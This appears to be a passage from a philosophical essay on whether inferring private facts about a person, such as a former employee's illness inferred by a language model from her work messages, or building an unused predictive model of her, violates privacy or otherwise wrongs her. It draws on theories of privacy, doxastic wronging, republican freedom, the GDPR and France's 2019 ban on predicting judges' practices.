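Access accounts avoid this result because they require that somebody actually gains access to the personal matter. Their implications for inference depend on whether inferring a fact counts as gaining access to it. If it does, the manager gains access to Ana's illness by reading the model's answer. If access means perceiving the thing itself, by reading a file or overhearing a telephone call, the manager has had access only to work messages.

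The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, contextual integrity, starts from the social norms that govern where information may go. Rumbold and Wilson (2018) summarise it in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*: the norms depend on the type of information, on who its subject, sender and recipient are, and on the terms on which it is shared. Patients, for example, tell a doctor their symptoms on the understanding that the doctor will keep them confidential. Ana's message cancelling a meeting went to colleagues so that they could rearrange their day. When the manager uses it to learn about her health, scheduling information becomes health information, which the manager would normally have only if Ana chose to share it.

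The manager is most clearly in the wrong on this account, even if the whole company could read the messages. But the account has a gap, because Ana sent the messages and nobody sent the fact that she was ill. We can condemn the inference only if we judge it by the norms for health information, whereas the manager will appeal to the norms for work messages. When the technology is new, there may be no settled custom for deciding which norms apply.

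### A right against being worked out

In 2014 Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity in the United Kingdom and Ireland, launched a web app called Radar. It alerted users when the public tweets of someone they followed suggested that the person might be struggling. The app did not tell the people it monitored or ask for their consent. Samaritans said that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. People who petitioned against the app complained that it collected and shared sensitive information about people's mental health, and Samaritans closed it permanently nine days after the launch.

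Rumbold and Wilson find the charity's reasoning in Thomson's work too. She held that people can waive their right to privacy over a picture by carelessly leaving it where a visitor could hardly miss it. The same reasoning seems to cover whatever the visitor can infer from the picture. Rumbold and Wilson reply that nobody waives a right by accident. Someone who leaves the keys in their car is careless, but anyone who drives it away is still a thief. If you give a neighbour the key to your garden to water the flowers, he may not use the swimming pool.

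In their view, people can accidentally make it impossible for others to respect the right in full. When the couple next door argue loudly, you can't help hearing that they are arguing. But you can avoid listening closely and keep what you heard to yourself, so you still have a duty to do both.

Applied to inference, this means the right covers whatever others could derive from information you have made public, unless you meant to make the derived facts public too. Their example is Annabel, a famous actress with a rare genetic disorder that she keeps secret. To promote medical research, she puts her DNA sequence online under her own name, unaware that a specialist could read the disorder from it. A researcher called Brian identifies the disorder from the sequence and tells the newspapers, and most people will agree that he has wronged her.

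That case is easy because of the newspapers. In a harder case, Annabel meets Sherlock Holmes at a party and tells him some stories, from which he deduces her condition. He tells nobody. Rumbold and Wilson accept that if Holmes knows she is trying to keep it private, he infringes her right to privacy just by making the effort to deduce it. They admit that this conclusion is surprising, and they qualify it in several ways.

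The main limit on the claim that inference can infringe privacy is that infringing a right is not always wrong overall. If you work out that your sister has lost her job and tell the family so that they can help her, you infringe her right to privacy, but you may be justified. You also have no duty to avoid conclusions you can't help drawing. If a friend claims to have spent the summer training as a chef, tasting his cooking may make it obvious whether he did. The right doesn't cover judgments of character either, because people were never entitled to keep private whether they are wise or modest. Finally, the duty applies only when you have reason to think that the information was once private and that the person would want it to stay so, which is why Brian could have announced the colour of Annabel's eyes without infringing her right.

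On this view Ana has a strong complaint. People usually want to keep an illness private, and she had told nobody at work, so the manager had good reason to think she wanted to keep hers private. The manager also sought out the conclusion by typing a question to the model. The infringement happens when the manager asks, even if the manager never shares the answer. A good enough reason might justify it, such as the company needing to know whom to warn about a toxic leak in her old office, though in that case it could simply ring her. Ana would have no complaint if the manager had only noticed in a meeting that she looked exhausted.

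The weak point of Rumbold and Wilson's account is how much it depends on intentions. People often have mixed feelings about what they reveal, and Rumbold and Wilson concede that someone who leaves a diary open, half hoping that a relative will read it, has neither clearly waived the right to privacy nor clearly kept it. Ana may never have thought about whether her calendar revealed anything. That seems a poor reason to deny her protection, and their account still protects her because it is enough that she would have objected. But other people then have to guess what she would have objected to.

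### A permission to infer

Mainz defends the opposite view, which he calls the Inference Principle. It holds that if you obtain information legitimately, you may draw any inference from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his first example, Smith tells Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis at home, and sends pictures. Smith doesn't realise that only people with damaged kidneys need dialysis, and he would rather Tom didn't know about his kidneys. Tom infers that Smith's kidneys are damaged, and it is hard to believe that he has violated Smith's rights by doing so.

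In his second example, Jones bores his neighbour Tim, a data scientist, with details of his pickup truck. Tim trains a model on public data and finds that owners of such trucks are very likely to vote Republican. He runs the model on Jones and learns how Jones probably votes, which Jones would have preferred to keep to himself. Mainz thinks Tim is as innocent as Tom. Jones chose to talk about his truck, the other data were public, and Tim merely combined the two.

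The argument resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of property, which holds that a distribution of goods is just if it arose by just steps from a just starting point. Mainz argues that if every step toward a conclusion was legitimate, it is difficult to see how the conclusion could be illegitimate. He adds a widely held assumption, again from Thomson, that nobody violates a man's right to privacy by "simply knowing something about him", so any violation must lie in how they found out.

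Mainz also argues that Rumbold and Wilson's view is too demanding. Suppose Tim already knows what the trucks reveal, and knows he won't be able to help drawing the conclusion. Then it seems he must look away when Jones drives up and put his fingers in his ears when Jones starts talking about the truck, even though Jones wants to tell him about it. If Tim were bad at logic, he might have to avoid taking a course in it. Rumbold and Wilson could answer that duties lapse when they are too burdensome. Mainz replies that if the interest in privacy is as important as they think, it should justify a good deal of effort before the duty lapses.

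This objection is strong when the inference happens in someone's head and much weaker when it happens in software. Ana's manager can avoid the inference by not typing a question, without having to look away from anything or unlearn any logic. Mainz says that Tim, too, leaves the inference to a computer and only reads the result. Mainz uses this to show that his principle would survive even if some thoughts could violate rights. But using a computer also removes the best excuse for the inference, because people can't easily control stray thoughts, whereas running a program on somebody's messages is a deliberate act.

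The argument from legitimate steps depends on every step being legitimate, including the inference itself. Someone who thinks that inferring private facts violates privacy will deny that this step is legitimate. Nozick's comparison can't settle the disagreement, because it applies only if every step was legitimate.

Mainz's principle also gives opposite results for Ana depending on what it means to hold information legitimately, and he takes no position on that. If the manager's right to read her messages is unrestricted, the principle permits any inference about her health. If the manager may read them only to run the team, a manager who copies them into a model to learn about her health no longer holds them legitimately for that use, and the principle does not apply. Mainz suggests something similar about a version of the dialysis case in which Tom asks leading questions because he knows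 what the answers will reveal. He says that Tom might then count as having deceived Smith, and so as having obtained the information illegitimately.

### Whether inference is like an X-ray

If the manager had X-rayed a locked drawer containing Ana's medical file, few people would defend the act. Munch argues that some statistical inferences are just as objectionable. His symmetry thesis is that there need be no moral difference between looking at someone's private information directly and inferring it with predictive technology.

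He reaches this conclusion by asking why the X-ray is wrong. The usual explanations are the owner's interest in controlling how others see them, or the risk that someone will misuse what they learn. He finds that the same explanations apply to an inference, either directly or with some plausible additions. A manager who is 91% sure that Ana was ill can treat her differently, or gossip about her, much as one who had read the file could.

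The difficulty for the thesis is that an X-ray usually produces knowledge, while a statistical inference produces only a probability. If most people with certain signs are ill and Ana has those signs, it follows only that she is probably ill. Munch thinks earlier writers passed over this difference too quickly. He answers that people have an interest in what he calls credal privacy, which concerns how confident others are about something as well as whether they know it. That seems right for high probabilities, since few people who wanted to hide an illness would be reassured that their employer was only 91% sure of it.

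The comparison with the X-ray is less convincing when the inferred probability is low. A single sign raised the probability that Ana was ill sevenfold, from 2% to 14%, but people make guesses of that quality about each other all day, and if all of them violated privacy, nobody could avoid violating it. The comparison is fair only when the inference is about as reliable as an X-ray would be, and the experiments with teenagers' messages suggest that inferences about moods and feelings often aren't.

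Mainz has a simpler explanation of why the two cases strike people differently. Whoever X-rays the drawer obtains the evidence itself illegitimately, by getting past a barrier that its owner put up, whereas the manager works from messages that Ana sent. This explanation works if the X-ray is wrong because it is a kind of trespass. If it is wrong because somebody set out to learn what another person was plainly keeping from them, and succeeded, then how they obtained the evidence matters much less.

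The case against Ana's manager therefore requires only a duty not to take deliberate steps, without justification, to discover what you have good reason to think someone is keeping from you. It doesn't require a general duty to police your thoughts about other people, which is the hardest part of Rumbold and Wilson's view to accept. Smith's doctor doesn't breach that narrower duty, but Tim does in most versions of the story, although the stakes are low.

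### Inferences from other people's data

The claim that each sign was eight times more likely among the ill had to come from observing many other people, some ill and some well, not from Ana's messages. Language models learn such patterns from the writing of millions of strangers, so an inference about Ana always rests partly on data she never controlled.

*Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2021) describes how American retailers used loyalty-card and credit-card records to find out which customers were pregnant. They looked for patterns in the earlier purchases of people who had bought baby products, then searched for those patterns among other shoppers. Sometimes they could identify a pregnancy before the woman's family knew. Mühlhoff calls the privacy at stake predictive privacy, and holds that it is violated when someone predicts sensitive information about a person from the data of many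 others, against that person's will or without their knowledge, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom.

The condition about decisions makes this definition narrower than the views above. Mühlhoff deliberately leaves open whether a prediction that nobody acts on could violate predictive privacy. If the manager reads the model's answer and does nothing, the definition does not apply to Ana. If Ana gets a less favorable reference because of the answer, her predictive privacy is violated, even if the software adjusted the reference by itself and no human learned about her health.

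Mühlhoff also objects to inferring something about one person from a statistic about their group, a step he calls the prediction gap. The 91% figure describes the 140 or so people who show all three signs. Anyone who treats Ana as ill is betting that she is one of the 128 who are ill and not one of the 12 who are not. It may be a good bet, but she suffers the consequences if it is wrong.

We might ask whether strangers wrong Ana by sharing data that make the inference possible. Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, consider identical twins, Peter and Carl. Peter takes a genetic test, learns he is predisposed to heart disease, and posts the result online. Carl is furious because he had kept his own identical result secret, and anyone who knows they are twins can now work it out. Peter claims a right to share facts about himself that Carl claims a right to keep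 private.

Munch and Mainz think that Carl may have a point but that it does not generalise. They rely on the philosopher Renée Bolinger's principle that our duties to others should depend on facts we could in principle find out. Suppose Miles tells a friend that his brother has been behaving oddly, and takes care to say nothing about his brother's health. The friend has been reading medical journals and recognises a disease. Miles could not have known what his friend would be able to infer, so it would be unfair to say he violated his brother's privacy. Most people who share things about themselves are in the same position. Twins are an exception because everybody knows that they share their genes. So are people who publish large anonymised datasets, since they can be expected to know how others might identify the people in them.

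So the colleagues who wrote in the team chat that Ana had left early again did not violate her privacy, and neither did the strangers whose posts were used to train the language model. Whoever combines the data is therefore responsible for the inference.

The same reasoning supports protecting people who share things about themselves. If sending a message waived Ana's rights over everything others might infer from it, she would constantly give up more than she could foresee. Munch and Mainz conclude that someone who shares a piece of information waives their right over that piece only. They don't say whether there is any right against inference. Their conclusion seems to conflict with Mainz's earlier paper, according to which people who waive their right over some information also waive it over whatever follows from it. The two are consistent only if Ana never had a right against inference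 to waive. In that case, the Inference Principle must rest on the absence of such a right, and Ana's choice to send the messages is irrelevant to the argument.

### When the inference is false

Of the 140 people with all three signs, about 12 are healthy. Suppose Ana was one of them. Her manager would receive the model's inference that she had been seriously ill, when she had only been sleeping badly and looking after a puppy.

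Mainz finds it strange to say that producing a false belief about someone violates their privacy, and this view has some plausibility. Many philosophers hold that people lose privacy only when others learn something true. Ana's actual health is, if anything, better hidden after a false inference than before it. Munch is less certain. He imagines a gay man about whom all the evidence suggests, wrongly, that he is almost certainly not gay. One might say that the man has lost no privacy because the evidence misleads, or that he has lost some because others have learned a truth about what is probable in his case. Mühlhoff thinks accuracy makes no difference, because decisions based on a wrong prediction can do as much damage as those based on a right one.

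Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate the manager's act from its result. A burglar who opens an empty safe learns no secrets but has still broken into it. Similarly, a manager who tries to discover an illness of Ana's does the same thing whether or not she is ill, and can't tell from the answer which is the case. An objection to deliberate prying therefore applies either way, while an objection to the loss of a secret applies only when the inference is true.

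A false inference can also wrong Ana in ways that have little to do with privacy. If the manager repeats it, he or she does something close to defamation, and acting on it treats Ana unfairly. Ana can also lose some privacy as a result, because the most convincing way to refute a false rumour about her health is to disclose the truth. Some philosophers would add that the manager may wrong her just by believing the inference, but that claim doesn't depend on privacy and needs its own defence.

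### Inferred data in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law since 2018, covers any information relating to an identifiable person that an organisation processes by computer or keeps in a filing system. It doesn't cover Holmes's deduction as long as it stays in his head, but it would almost certainly cover the model's answer about Ana if her company were in the EU.

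The leading judgment on this point concerns Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland who failed a professional exam and asked to see his marked script. Ireland's data protection commissioner considered that an exam script was not personal data, but in 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that both Nowak's answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. The court reasoned that "any information" in the definition of personal data includes opinions and assessments, as long as they relate to the person by their content, purpose or effect. An examiner's comment is a conclusion about how well a candidate understands the subject, so this reasoning extends naturally to conclusions that software draws about people.

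The GDPR and the law before it let people correct inaccurate data about themselves, but the court in Nowak's case explained that this would not allow a candidate to correct wrong answers after the exam. Whether data are accurate depends on their purpose, and the purpose of the script was to record what he knew on the day. He could complain if the examiners had mixed up two candidates' papers. By analogy, Ana might obtain a copy of the model's conclusion and still find it hard to have it changed if the company insisted that it was only an estimate. In 2014, the same court had held that the legal analysis in an immigrant's residence file was not itself personal data, which leaves some doubt about how much of an organisation's reasoning a person can demand to see.

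Health data have stronger protection. An organisation may not process them unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, such as the person's explicit consent. In 2022 the Court of Justice held, in a case from Lithuania, that this protection extends to information that reveals sensitive facts only indirectly. For example, publishing the name of an official's partner can let people infer the official's sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, a finding that Ana was ill would count as health data, even if none of her messages mentions an illness. The company would then need one of the exceptions, and permission to read her work messages isn't among them.

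The legal scholar Sandra Wachter and the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that the law protects people much better against data collection than against the conclusions organisations draw from the data. They proposed a right to reasonable inferences, which would apply when an organisation makes important decisions using inferences that invade privacy, damage reputations or are hard to verify. The organisation would have to explain beforehand why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and methods are reliable. Afterwards, the person could challenge an inference that failed these tests.

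Mainz, by contrast, advises policymakers that they should probably not extend privacy law to inferences from legitimately obtained information. Under the proposal, Ana's manager would have to say why late-night messages are a proper basis for conclusions about anyone's health, and why a former employee's health matters to the company. Neither question seems to have a good answer, and making the model more accurate would not provide one. But Ana can challenge an inference only if she knows about it, and she will probably never hear of it if her manager asks the model one question, reads the answer and closes the window.

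## Whether keeping an unused model can wrong its target

Suppose Ana's manager builds a model of her on a Friday. The manager uses only messages that the company holds lawfully, breaks no promise or policy by using them, and saves the model in a private folder. Nobody opens it. On Monday the manager reconsiders and deletes the model and every backup. Ana never hears about it, and her life goes as it would have if the model had never been built.

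An unused model is the hardest case for anyone who thinks a model can wrong its target. Nobody has inferred a private fact about Ana, so theories of privacy offer little basis for a complaint. Nobody has steered her, spoken in her name or decided anything about her. If she has a complaint, it must be that someone built the model and kept it.

If the unopened model is a folder of messages with instructions for a general AI agent, like the packages that the colleague tool produces, it is little more than an archive, and no computer has predicted anything about Ana. If the manager instead fine-tuned a language model, the software has already predicted her words many thousands of times, because training consists of predicting the next word in her emails and adjusting the model's settings after each error. But no person read those predictions, and a phone keyboard makes the same kind of prediction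 about its owner all day. It would be odd if Ana's complaint depended on which method the manager chose.

### The parity argument

Anyone who worked beside Ana for years could say roughly how she would take a cancelled holiday or a vague instruction. Chess players prepare for a rival by imagining the rival's replies, and barristers rehearse a cross-examination against an imagined witness. Few people would say that this wrongs the rival or the witness, and it is hard to see how anyone could hold a conversation without some of it. A sceptic can turn this into an argument:

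1. A detailed picture of someone in your head, formed from what you legitimately know, does not wrong that person.
2. An unopened model built from the same knowledge does not differ from such a picture in any way that matters morally.
3. So the unopened model does not wrong that person either.

Most people who dislike the model will dispute the second premise, and software does differ from a mental picture in several ways.

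A detailed model might predict a person's behavior more precisely than a spouse of thirty years could, though today's models still make many mistakes about individuals. Even if it did, precision is a strange thing to object to on its own, since a perceptive friend does not wrong us more than an unobservant one does. Precision matters because it makes the model more useful to someone who means to use it.

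The manager's impression of Ana will fade in a few years, and will change if they meet again, while the file will still represent Ana as she was when she left. That is a good reason to delete such files after a while. But old letters and photographs last too, and people can usually keep them without wronging anyone.

Copying is more serious because it takes seconds, and the person who receives the file may never have met Ana. Her manager can describe her to a successor but can't hand over the ability to predict her, which comes from years of working together. Unlike a copied file, the manager also has a conscience and whatever loyalty Ana earned over those years.

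A model can also answer unlimited questions, including ten thousand versions of the same one, whereas a person can imagine only a handful of conversations with Ana before getting tired or before the imagined Ana starts agreeing with everything. This is probably the largest practical difference between modelling Ana and imagining her, but it concerns what someone can do with the model, and the manager never asked the model anything.

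Understanding somebody one-sidedly doesn't seem to be a wrong in itself, even when the holder of a model has no relationship with its target, who then has no chance to learn anything in return or to correct a false impression. Biographers form detailed pictures of people they have never met, and if we object, it is to what they publish or how they got their material.

Most of the moral concern, then, comes from copying a model and questioning it, and precision makes both more serious. These risks make a model dangerous, but they don't show that the manager wronged Ana by building one that nobody copied or questioned.

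The manager did expose Ana to a risk over the weekend, since a thief might have taken the file or the manager might have given in to temptation. *When Beliefs Wrong* (Schroeder 2018) describes a woman, Gretchen, who knows that Alex is hiding in one of three closets and fires a gun into one of the doors. Alex is behind a different door and is unharmed. Schroeder is inclined to think that Gretchen still acted wrongly, because a substantial risk of harm matters in itself, but also thinks that a very low risk of wronging someone is at most a very minor wrong. The file spent two days in a well-protected folder, so Ana's complaint would be about as serious as one against a colleague who left her home address on a desk overnight.

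### Whether beliefs can wrong people

The first premise of the parity argument is also disputable. Several philosophers hold that we can wrong people merely by what we believe about them, which they call doxastic wronging. If they are right, the manager could wrong someone just by having a mental picture of them, and keeping a model that resembles that picture could wrong them too.

Quanbeck, in *Belief, Blame, and Inquiry*, recounts the best-known example, from a 2019 paper by the philosophers Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder. You have struggled with alcohol for years and have been sober for eight months. At a reception you drink nothing, but a visiting speaker spills wine on your sleeve. At home your spouse smells it, and you can see from her eyes that she thinks you have started drinking again. Basu and Schroeder think you would feel that she owes you an apology. An apology for failing to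 ask first, or for letting the belief show, would not be enough if she went on believing it.

Basu (2021), in *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, gives three features of such a wrong. It is done to a particular person, it lies in the belief and not in anything the believer does about it, and it depends on the belief's content. Basu illustrates them with a scene from the television comedy *Grace and Frankie*, in which a mother offers to apologise for unkind things she said about her daughters in an interview. One daughter replies that the problem is that her mother believed those things, not that she said them.

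An obvious objection is that beliefs should follow the evidence, and a sleeve that smells of wine is evidence. Basu and Schroeder reply that when a false belief would do moral harm, the believer needs more evidence to be justified in holding it, a view called moral encroachment. Schroeder compares this to a peanut allergy. Someone with the allergy will want better evidence that a sandwich contains almond butter rather than peanut butter, because a mistake would harm them more.

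According to Schroeder, a belief wrongs someone when it falsely diminishes them. A belief diminishes someone if it represents what they contribute through their own agency as worse, or as less of a contribution. A personnel manager who suspects a young married applicant of wanting the job for its maternity benefits diminishes her in the first way. Schroeder also mentions Phyllis, who assumes that her Asian neighbour is good at maths. Her belief is flattering, but it relies on a stereotype instead of considering the neighbour as an individual.

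It follows that true beliefs never wrong anyone, since the moral reason against such a belief is the harm of being mistaken. If the applicant really does want the job for the maternity benefits, the personnel manager's belief does not wrong her. An accurate model of Ana would not wrong her either, however unflattering it was. Schroeder qualifies this by adding that a belief can be subjectively wrong, meaning wrong given the believer's evidence, even if it is true. So the accuracy of an untested model of Ana's character would not by itself excuse a manager who trusted it.

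This account counts against inaccurate models. Today's models tend to make people look more average and more consistent than they are. A model that derives all of Ana's answers from two or three traits, and can't account for the year she went sailing, represents her as shaping her own life less than she does. This is close to what Schroeder means by diminishing someone, and on that view a manager who believed such a model would be at fault.

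Basu is less sure that truth is a complete defence. A burglar who reads your love letters forms true beliefs about you, and so does anyone who looks up a person whose private details a stranger has posted online. Basu tentatively suggests that forming a true belief about someone can carry its own moral risk when they wanted to keep the matter private. This would count against an accurate model of Ana only where it covered private matters, which would hardly include how she answers a routine email.

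Enoch and Spectre, in *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, reject the idea that a belief can itself wrong someone. Suppose your spouse doesn't quite believe that you are drinking, but her confidence that you are rises from 10% to 80%. You would be hurt in much the same way as if she believed it, and might want the same apology. But 80% may be what the evidence supports. Moral encroachment, the view that moral stakes can raise the amount of evidence a belief needs, doesn't help here, because a degree of confidence has no such threshold. That leaves defenders of doxastic wronging with two unattractive options. They can exclude the case of rising confidence, although the hurt seems to be the same, or they can accept that morality sometimes requires people to misjudge the evidence.

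Enoch and Spectre think the real duties concern the actions surrounding a belief, rather than the belief itself. Your spouse may owe it to you to hear you out or look for more evidence before making up her mind. You may also want her to examine the evidence carefully and find you innocent, but they argue that this is only a wish that the evidence were different. They compare it to wanting somebody to find you attractive, which people can care about deeply even though nobody wrongs them by not being attracted to them.

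Quanbeck defends doxastic wronging by distinguishing belief from confidence. To believe something is to treat the question as settled, whereas a degree of confidence leaves it open, so a belief can wrong you by settling the question too soon. A belief can also amount to blaming you, which a degree of confidence can't. If this is right, a well-founded estimate that Ana was 91% likely to have been ill would not wrong her, but a manager who read it and treated the question as settled might.

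Enoch and Spectre's point about confidence is hard to answer, and the duties they describe cover most of what Ana could reasonably want. A manager who can easily call her should not rely on a model's answer alone. Quanbeck's view leads to much the same advice. Neither view gives her grounds to complain about the deleted model, because the manager drew no conclusion from it.

### Whether a model believes anything

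A defender of doxastic wronging might say that the model itself had beliefs about Ana. People keep their beliefs while they sleep. A spouse who goes to bed convinced that you have been drinking still believes it during the night. Perhaps an unopened model holds beliefs in the same dormant way, and perhaps it can do so without feeling anything.

But the sleeping spouse's belief will affect what she says at breakfast, and she can owe you an apology. Basu describes believing as committing yourself to the truth of what you believe. If the mother in *Grace and Frankie* had told the interviewer a useful lie, her daughters would have had a different complaint, and if she had only feared that they were failures, they might have had none. A model answers as Ana without any such commitment. If it outputs "I would take the lower offer", it is imitating Ana, as an actor might. The sentence becomes a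 claim about her only when somebody treats it as evidence of what she would do. Even if some software has beliefs in a thin sense, Ana has no relationship with it in which she could expect better.

The remaining possibility is that the attitude of whoever built the model wrongs Ana. Suppose the manager built it out of contempt, thinking Ana so predictable that a program could replace her. If contempt can wrong her, it did so before Friday and would have continued to do so even if the manager had never built the model. The manager might instead have been curious about the technology, or have missed her. The file could be identical in all three cases. It is at most evidence of the manager's attitude, and whether that attitude wrongs her doesn't depend on the file.

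### The objective attitude

One attitude may be harder to separate from the file, because it seems to be part of modelling someone. In his 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", the philosopher P. F. Strawson called it the objective attitude, in which we see a person as something to be "managed or handled or cured or trained". He contrasted it with the participant attitude, in which we expect goodwill from others and feel gratitude or resentment depending on whether we get it. You might take the objective attitude towards a drunk stranger shouting at you on a train, when you give up arguing and work out how to calm him down.

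Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, extend the contrast from how we treat people to how we think about them. They hold that a belief wrongs someone in just the way an action does, by showing less regard than that person is entitled to expect. Their main example comes from the film *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. In Ripley's room, Marge finds a ring she had given to her missing fiancé, and she correctly suspects Ripley. The fiancé's father dismisses her suspicion as female intuition. Basu (2018), in *Can Beliefs Wrong?*, explains that on their view he wrongs her by refusing to reason with her. He treats her suspicion as a fact about her rather than as a contribution to a question they shared.

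Basu also describes the philosophers Sarah Paul and Jennifer Morton's related distinction between engaging with someone as a reasoner and taking a diagnostic stance, in which you explain and predict the person's behaviour as you would that of a mechanism. Building a predictive model of Ana seems purely diagnostic. If that stance wrongs her, the manager wronged her on Friday afternoon, and deleting the file on Monday didn't undo the wrong.

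Decent people often take the objective attitude, so this argument proves too much unless it allows for that. A teacher works out which pupils will lose interest after lunch, and a friend waits for the right evening to break bad news. Strawson himself thought we could take the attitude towards anyone for a time, for instance out of curiosity. Marušić and White object to a *wholly* objective attitude, which leaves no room for the expectation that each person will take the other into account. Basu borrows an example of a wholly objective attitude from the philosopher Hilde Lindemann, in which a doctor calls a patient a plant and tells a medical student to make sure the plant gets watered. The patient will probably never understand the remark, but the doctor's way of thinking about her excludes her from the human community. A model of how Ana reasons, argues and writes doesn't exclude her in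 this way.

Prediction doesn't have to deny anyone's agency either. *Prediction and Decision* (Hieronymi, 2026) is mainly about people who predict their own choices, and it argues that you can be certain about a decision and still make it. You may be sure that you will marry your partner, but the outcome still depends on your decision, so you still have to make it. Your reasons for marrying are no worse for being foreseeable. In Hieronymi's most extreme example, neuroscientists put a chip in your brain that will make you decide to go for a walk at lunchtime. Even if you believe them completely, predicting that decision is still different from making it.

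Hieronymi adds that your best friend can be as certain as you are, because she knows what you care about and what you will find convincing. Similarly, a colleague who is sure that Ana is too honest to falsify an invoice is complimenting her. The prediction is about how Ana will respond to reasons, and it would be worthless if she didn't respond to them.

Software may not predict in that way. The system that forecast people's purchases from seven survey answers used what those answers revealed about their traits, regardless of their reasons for buying a particular product. Someone using such a model would know what Ana was likely to do without understanding why. But a waiter who starts making a regular customer's breakfast when she walks in may not know why she likes it either, and he isn't insulting her. Taking the objective attitude toward someone wrongs them when it means relying on prediction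 instead of having a conversation they were owed. The manager owed no such conversation that weekend.

### The incomputable self

A model could also be objectionable because no computation can capture what a person is. The legal scholar Hildebrandt (2019), in *Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self*, argues that the right to privacy should protect this incomputable side of people. Hildebrandt means that a person's life can be translated into data, but something always gets lost, and it is a mistake to confuse the data with the person. The term has a different meaning in computer science, where a problem is incomputable if no single algorithm always gives the correct yes-or-no answer.

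According to Hildebrandt, the first-person point of view gets lost. The argument draws on the philosopher George Herbert Mead, who distinguished the "me" from the "I". The "me" is the picture of myself that I build from how other people see and address me. The "I" is whoever is looking at that picture and can accept or resist it. If I try to describe the "I", the description becomes part of the picture, and I am again the one looking at it. So the manager's model, however good, belongs with the "me". If Ana saw a model that predicted she would be cautious in everything, she might recognise herself in it, or she might resist it by booking a passage across the Atlantic.

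Hildebrandt claims that there are always several ways to compute a person from their behaviour, each leading to a different identity, and that finding your own way among these is part of being an agent. Hildebrandt does not hold that people are computable except for a small secret core.

A critic can reply that if the self is incomputable, nobody can steal it by computing. The manager had one version of Ana's "me" in a folder, and each of her colleagues has another in their head. An accurate prediction would not refute Hildebrandt, who doesn't say that people are unpredictable, and it would not show that Ana had lost anything.

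Hildebrandt's main concern, though, is that people who rely on the computed version will rearrange other people's surroundings to fit it, which can do damage whether or not the version is correct. If a company assigned work, training and promotion according to one official model of each employee, the staff would have fewer chances to become anything else. This is a good argument against giving one model so much authority, but a poor one against building models. Hildebrandt does not reject machine learning, but calls for designs that let the people affected take part and contest the results. By the same reasoning, a second model of Ana that contradicted the first might even benefit her.

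Following the computer scientist Philip Agre, Hildebrandt also notes that systems that depend on data tend to reorganise people's activities to collect it. If employees knew that any manager could turn their chats into a model of them, many would start writing with the model in mind, whether or not anyone ever opened one. This didn't happen to Ana, because her manager acted in secret and only once, but it is a drawback of letting managers in general make such models.

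### Power that nobody uses

The manager's model also gave the manager power while it sat in the folder. Philip Pettit, the best-known recent defender of the republican tradition in political philosophy, argues that power over people can make them unfree even if nobody exercises it. His standard example is a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave can do what he likes, but only as long as the master stays kind. Pettit calls this domination, which means being subject to someone else's unchecked power to interfere.

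Ana's manager still has a say over her reference and her unpaid bonus. A good model of how she responds to pressure would make that power more effective, and between Friday and Monday only the manager's self-restraint protected her from that use. She couldn't object because she didn't know about the model. This argument doesn't depend on anyone drawing an inference, forming a belief or causing harm, so it suits an unused model better than any argument in the debate about doxastic wronging.

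How much power a model adds depends on how accurate it is and on what else its holder can do to the target. A stranger in another country with a perfect model of Ana would have little power over her if they had no dealings with her. The manager has some power over her even without a model. If models predict bargaining as poorly as the economic games with real payments suggest, the manager's model may have added almost nothing to that power.

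The deletion raises a bigger problem for the argument. On Monday evening the manager still had Ana's messages and the software, and could have rebuilt the model in an afternoon. If the power to build it dominates her, it did so before Friday and still did after Monday, and having the finished model only saved a few hours' work. Her complaint is then about the archive and the lack of any check on what her former manager may do with it. That complaint may well be sound, but it applies just as much to nearly every other employer that keeps old email, including those that never built a model.

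The argument is stronger when only the model remains. Suppose the company deletes Ana's messages on schedule but keeps a model trained on them. It still has most of the power the messages gave it, but Ana, who may have been notified that her data are gone, has good reason to think that power is gone too.

Critics of Pettit point out that nearly everyone is in a position to interfere with somebody. Any passer-by could push you into the road. The usual reply is that laws and other people's reactions keep the passer-by in check, so you don't depend on his goodwill. Similar checks can apply to the use of models. If the company logged every use, required someone other than the manager to approve each one and told Ana that the model existed, she would depend much less on the manager's restraint, even if the company kept the model for years.

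The manager could also have wronged Ana by breaking a rule that people have good reason to insist on, which is how, on Healey's account, the man who naps in a stranger's bed wrongs its owner. A ban on building any model of anyone without consent would be too broad, since it would cover the chess player's practice engine and perhaps the son's model of his late father. It is easier to defend a narrower rule that people who hold power over someone should not secretly build a model of that person. Those under such power can't see which models get opened and which get deleted, so a rule that forbids only misuse does them little good.

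The rule also answers the parity argument. People can choose not to build software, but they could not obey a rule against forming impressions of those they manage. We can therefore treat models and mental pictures differently without finding anything wrong with the model itself.

If that rule is right, the manager wronged Ana, but only slightly, and deleting the model was most of what the manager could do to make up for it. A chess rival who did the same thing did not wrong his opponent. Someone who thinks the rule should forbid only the use of such models will conclude that the manager didn't wrong Ana either. Inspecting the deleted file more closely would not settle this disagreement, which is about how far we can trust people with power to keep such a model without using it.

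### The French ban on predicting judges

Since 2019, France has had a law against modelling judges and court staff. Article 33 of the French Parliament's *Loi no 2019-222 du 23 mars 2019* (2019) bans reusing their identity data with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their real or supposed professional practices. The same article covers the publication of court decisions as open data, in which judges' names normally remain visible. Terlier, Forteza and colleagues (2018) added the ban to the bill through *Amendement no 1425*, for both the ordinary and the administrative courts. The government then reworded it in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement no 800* to also protect clerks of the commercial courts, who are not civil servants.

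*Place des algorithmes dans le secteur juridique* (2022) confirms that breaching the final law is a crime. The amendment sets the same penalty as for collecting personal data unfairly, which is up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000.

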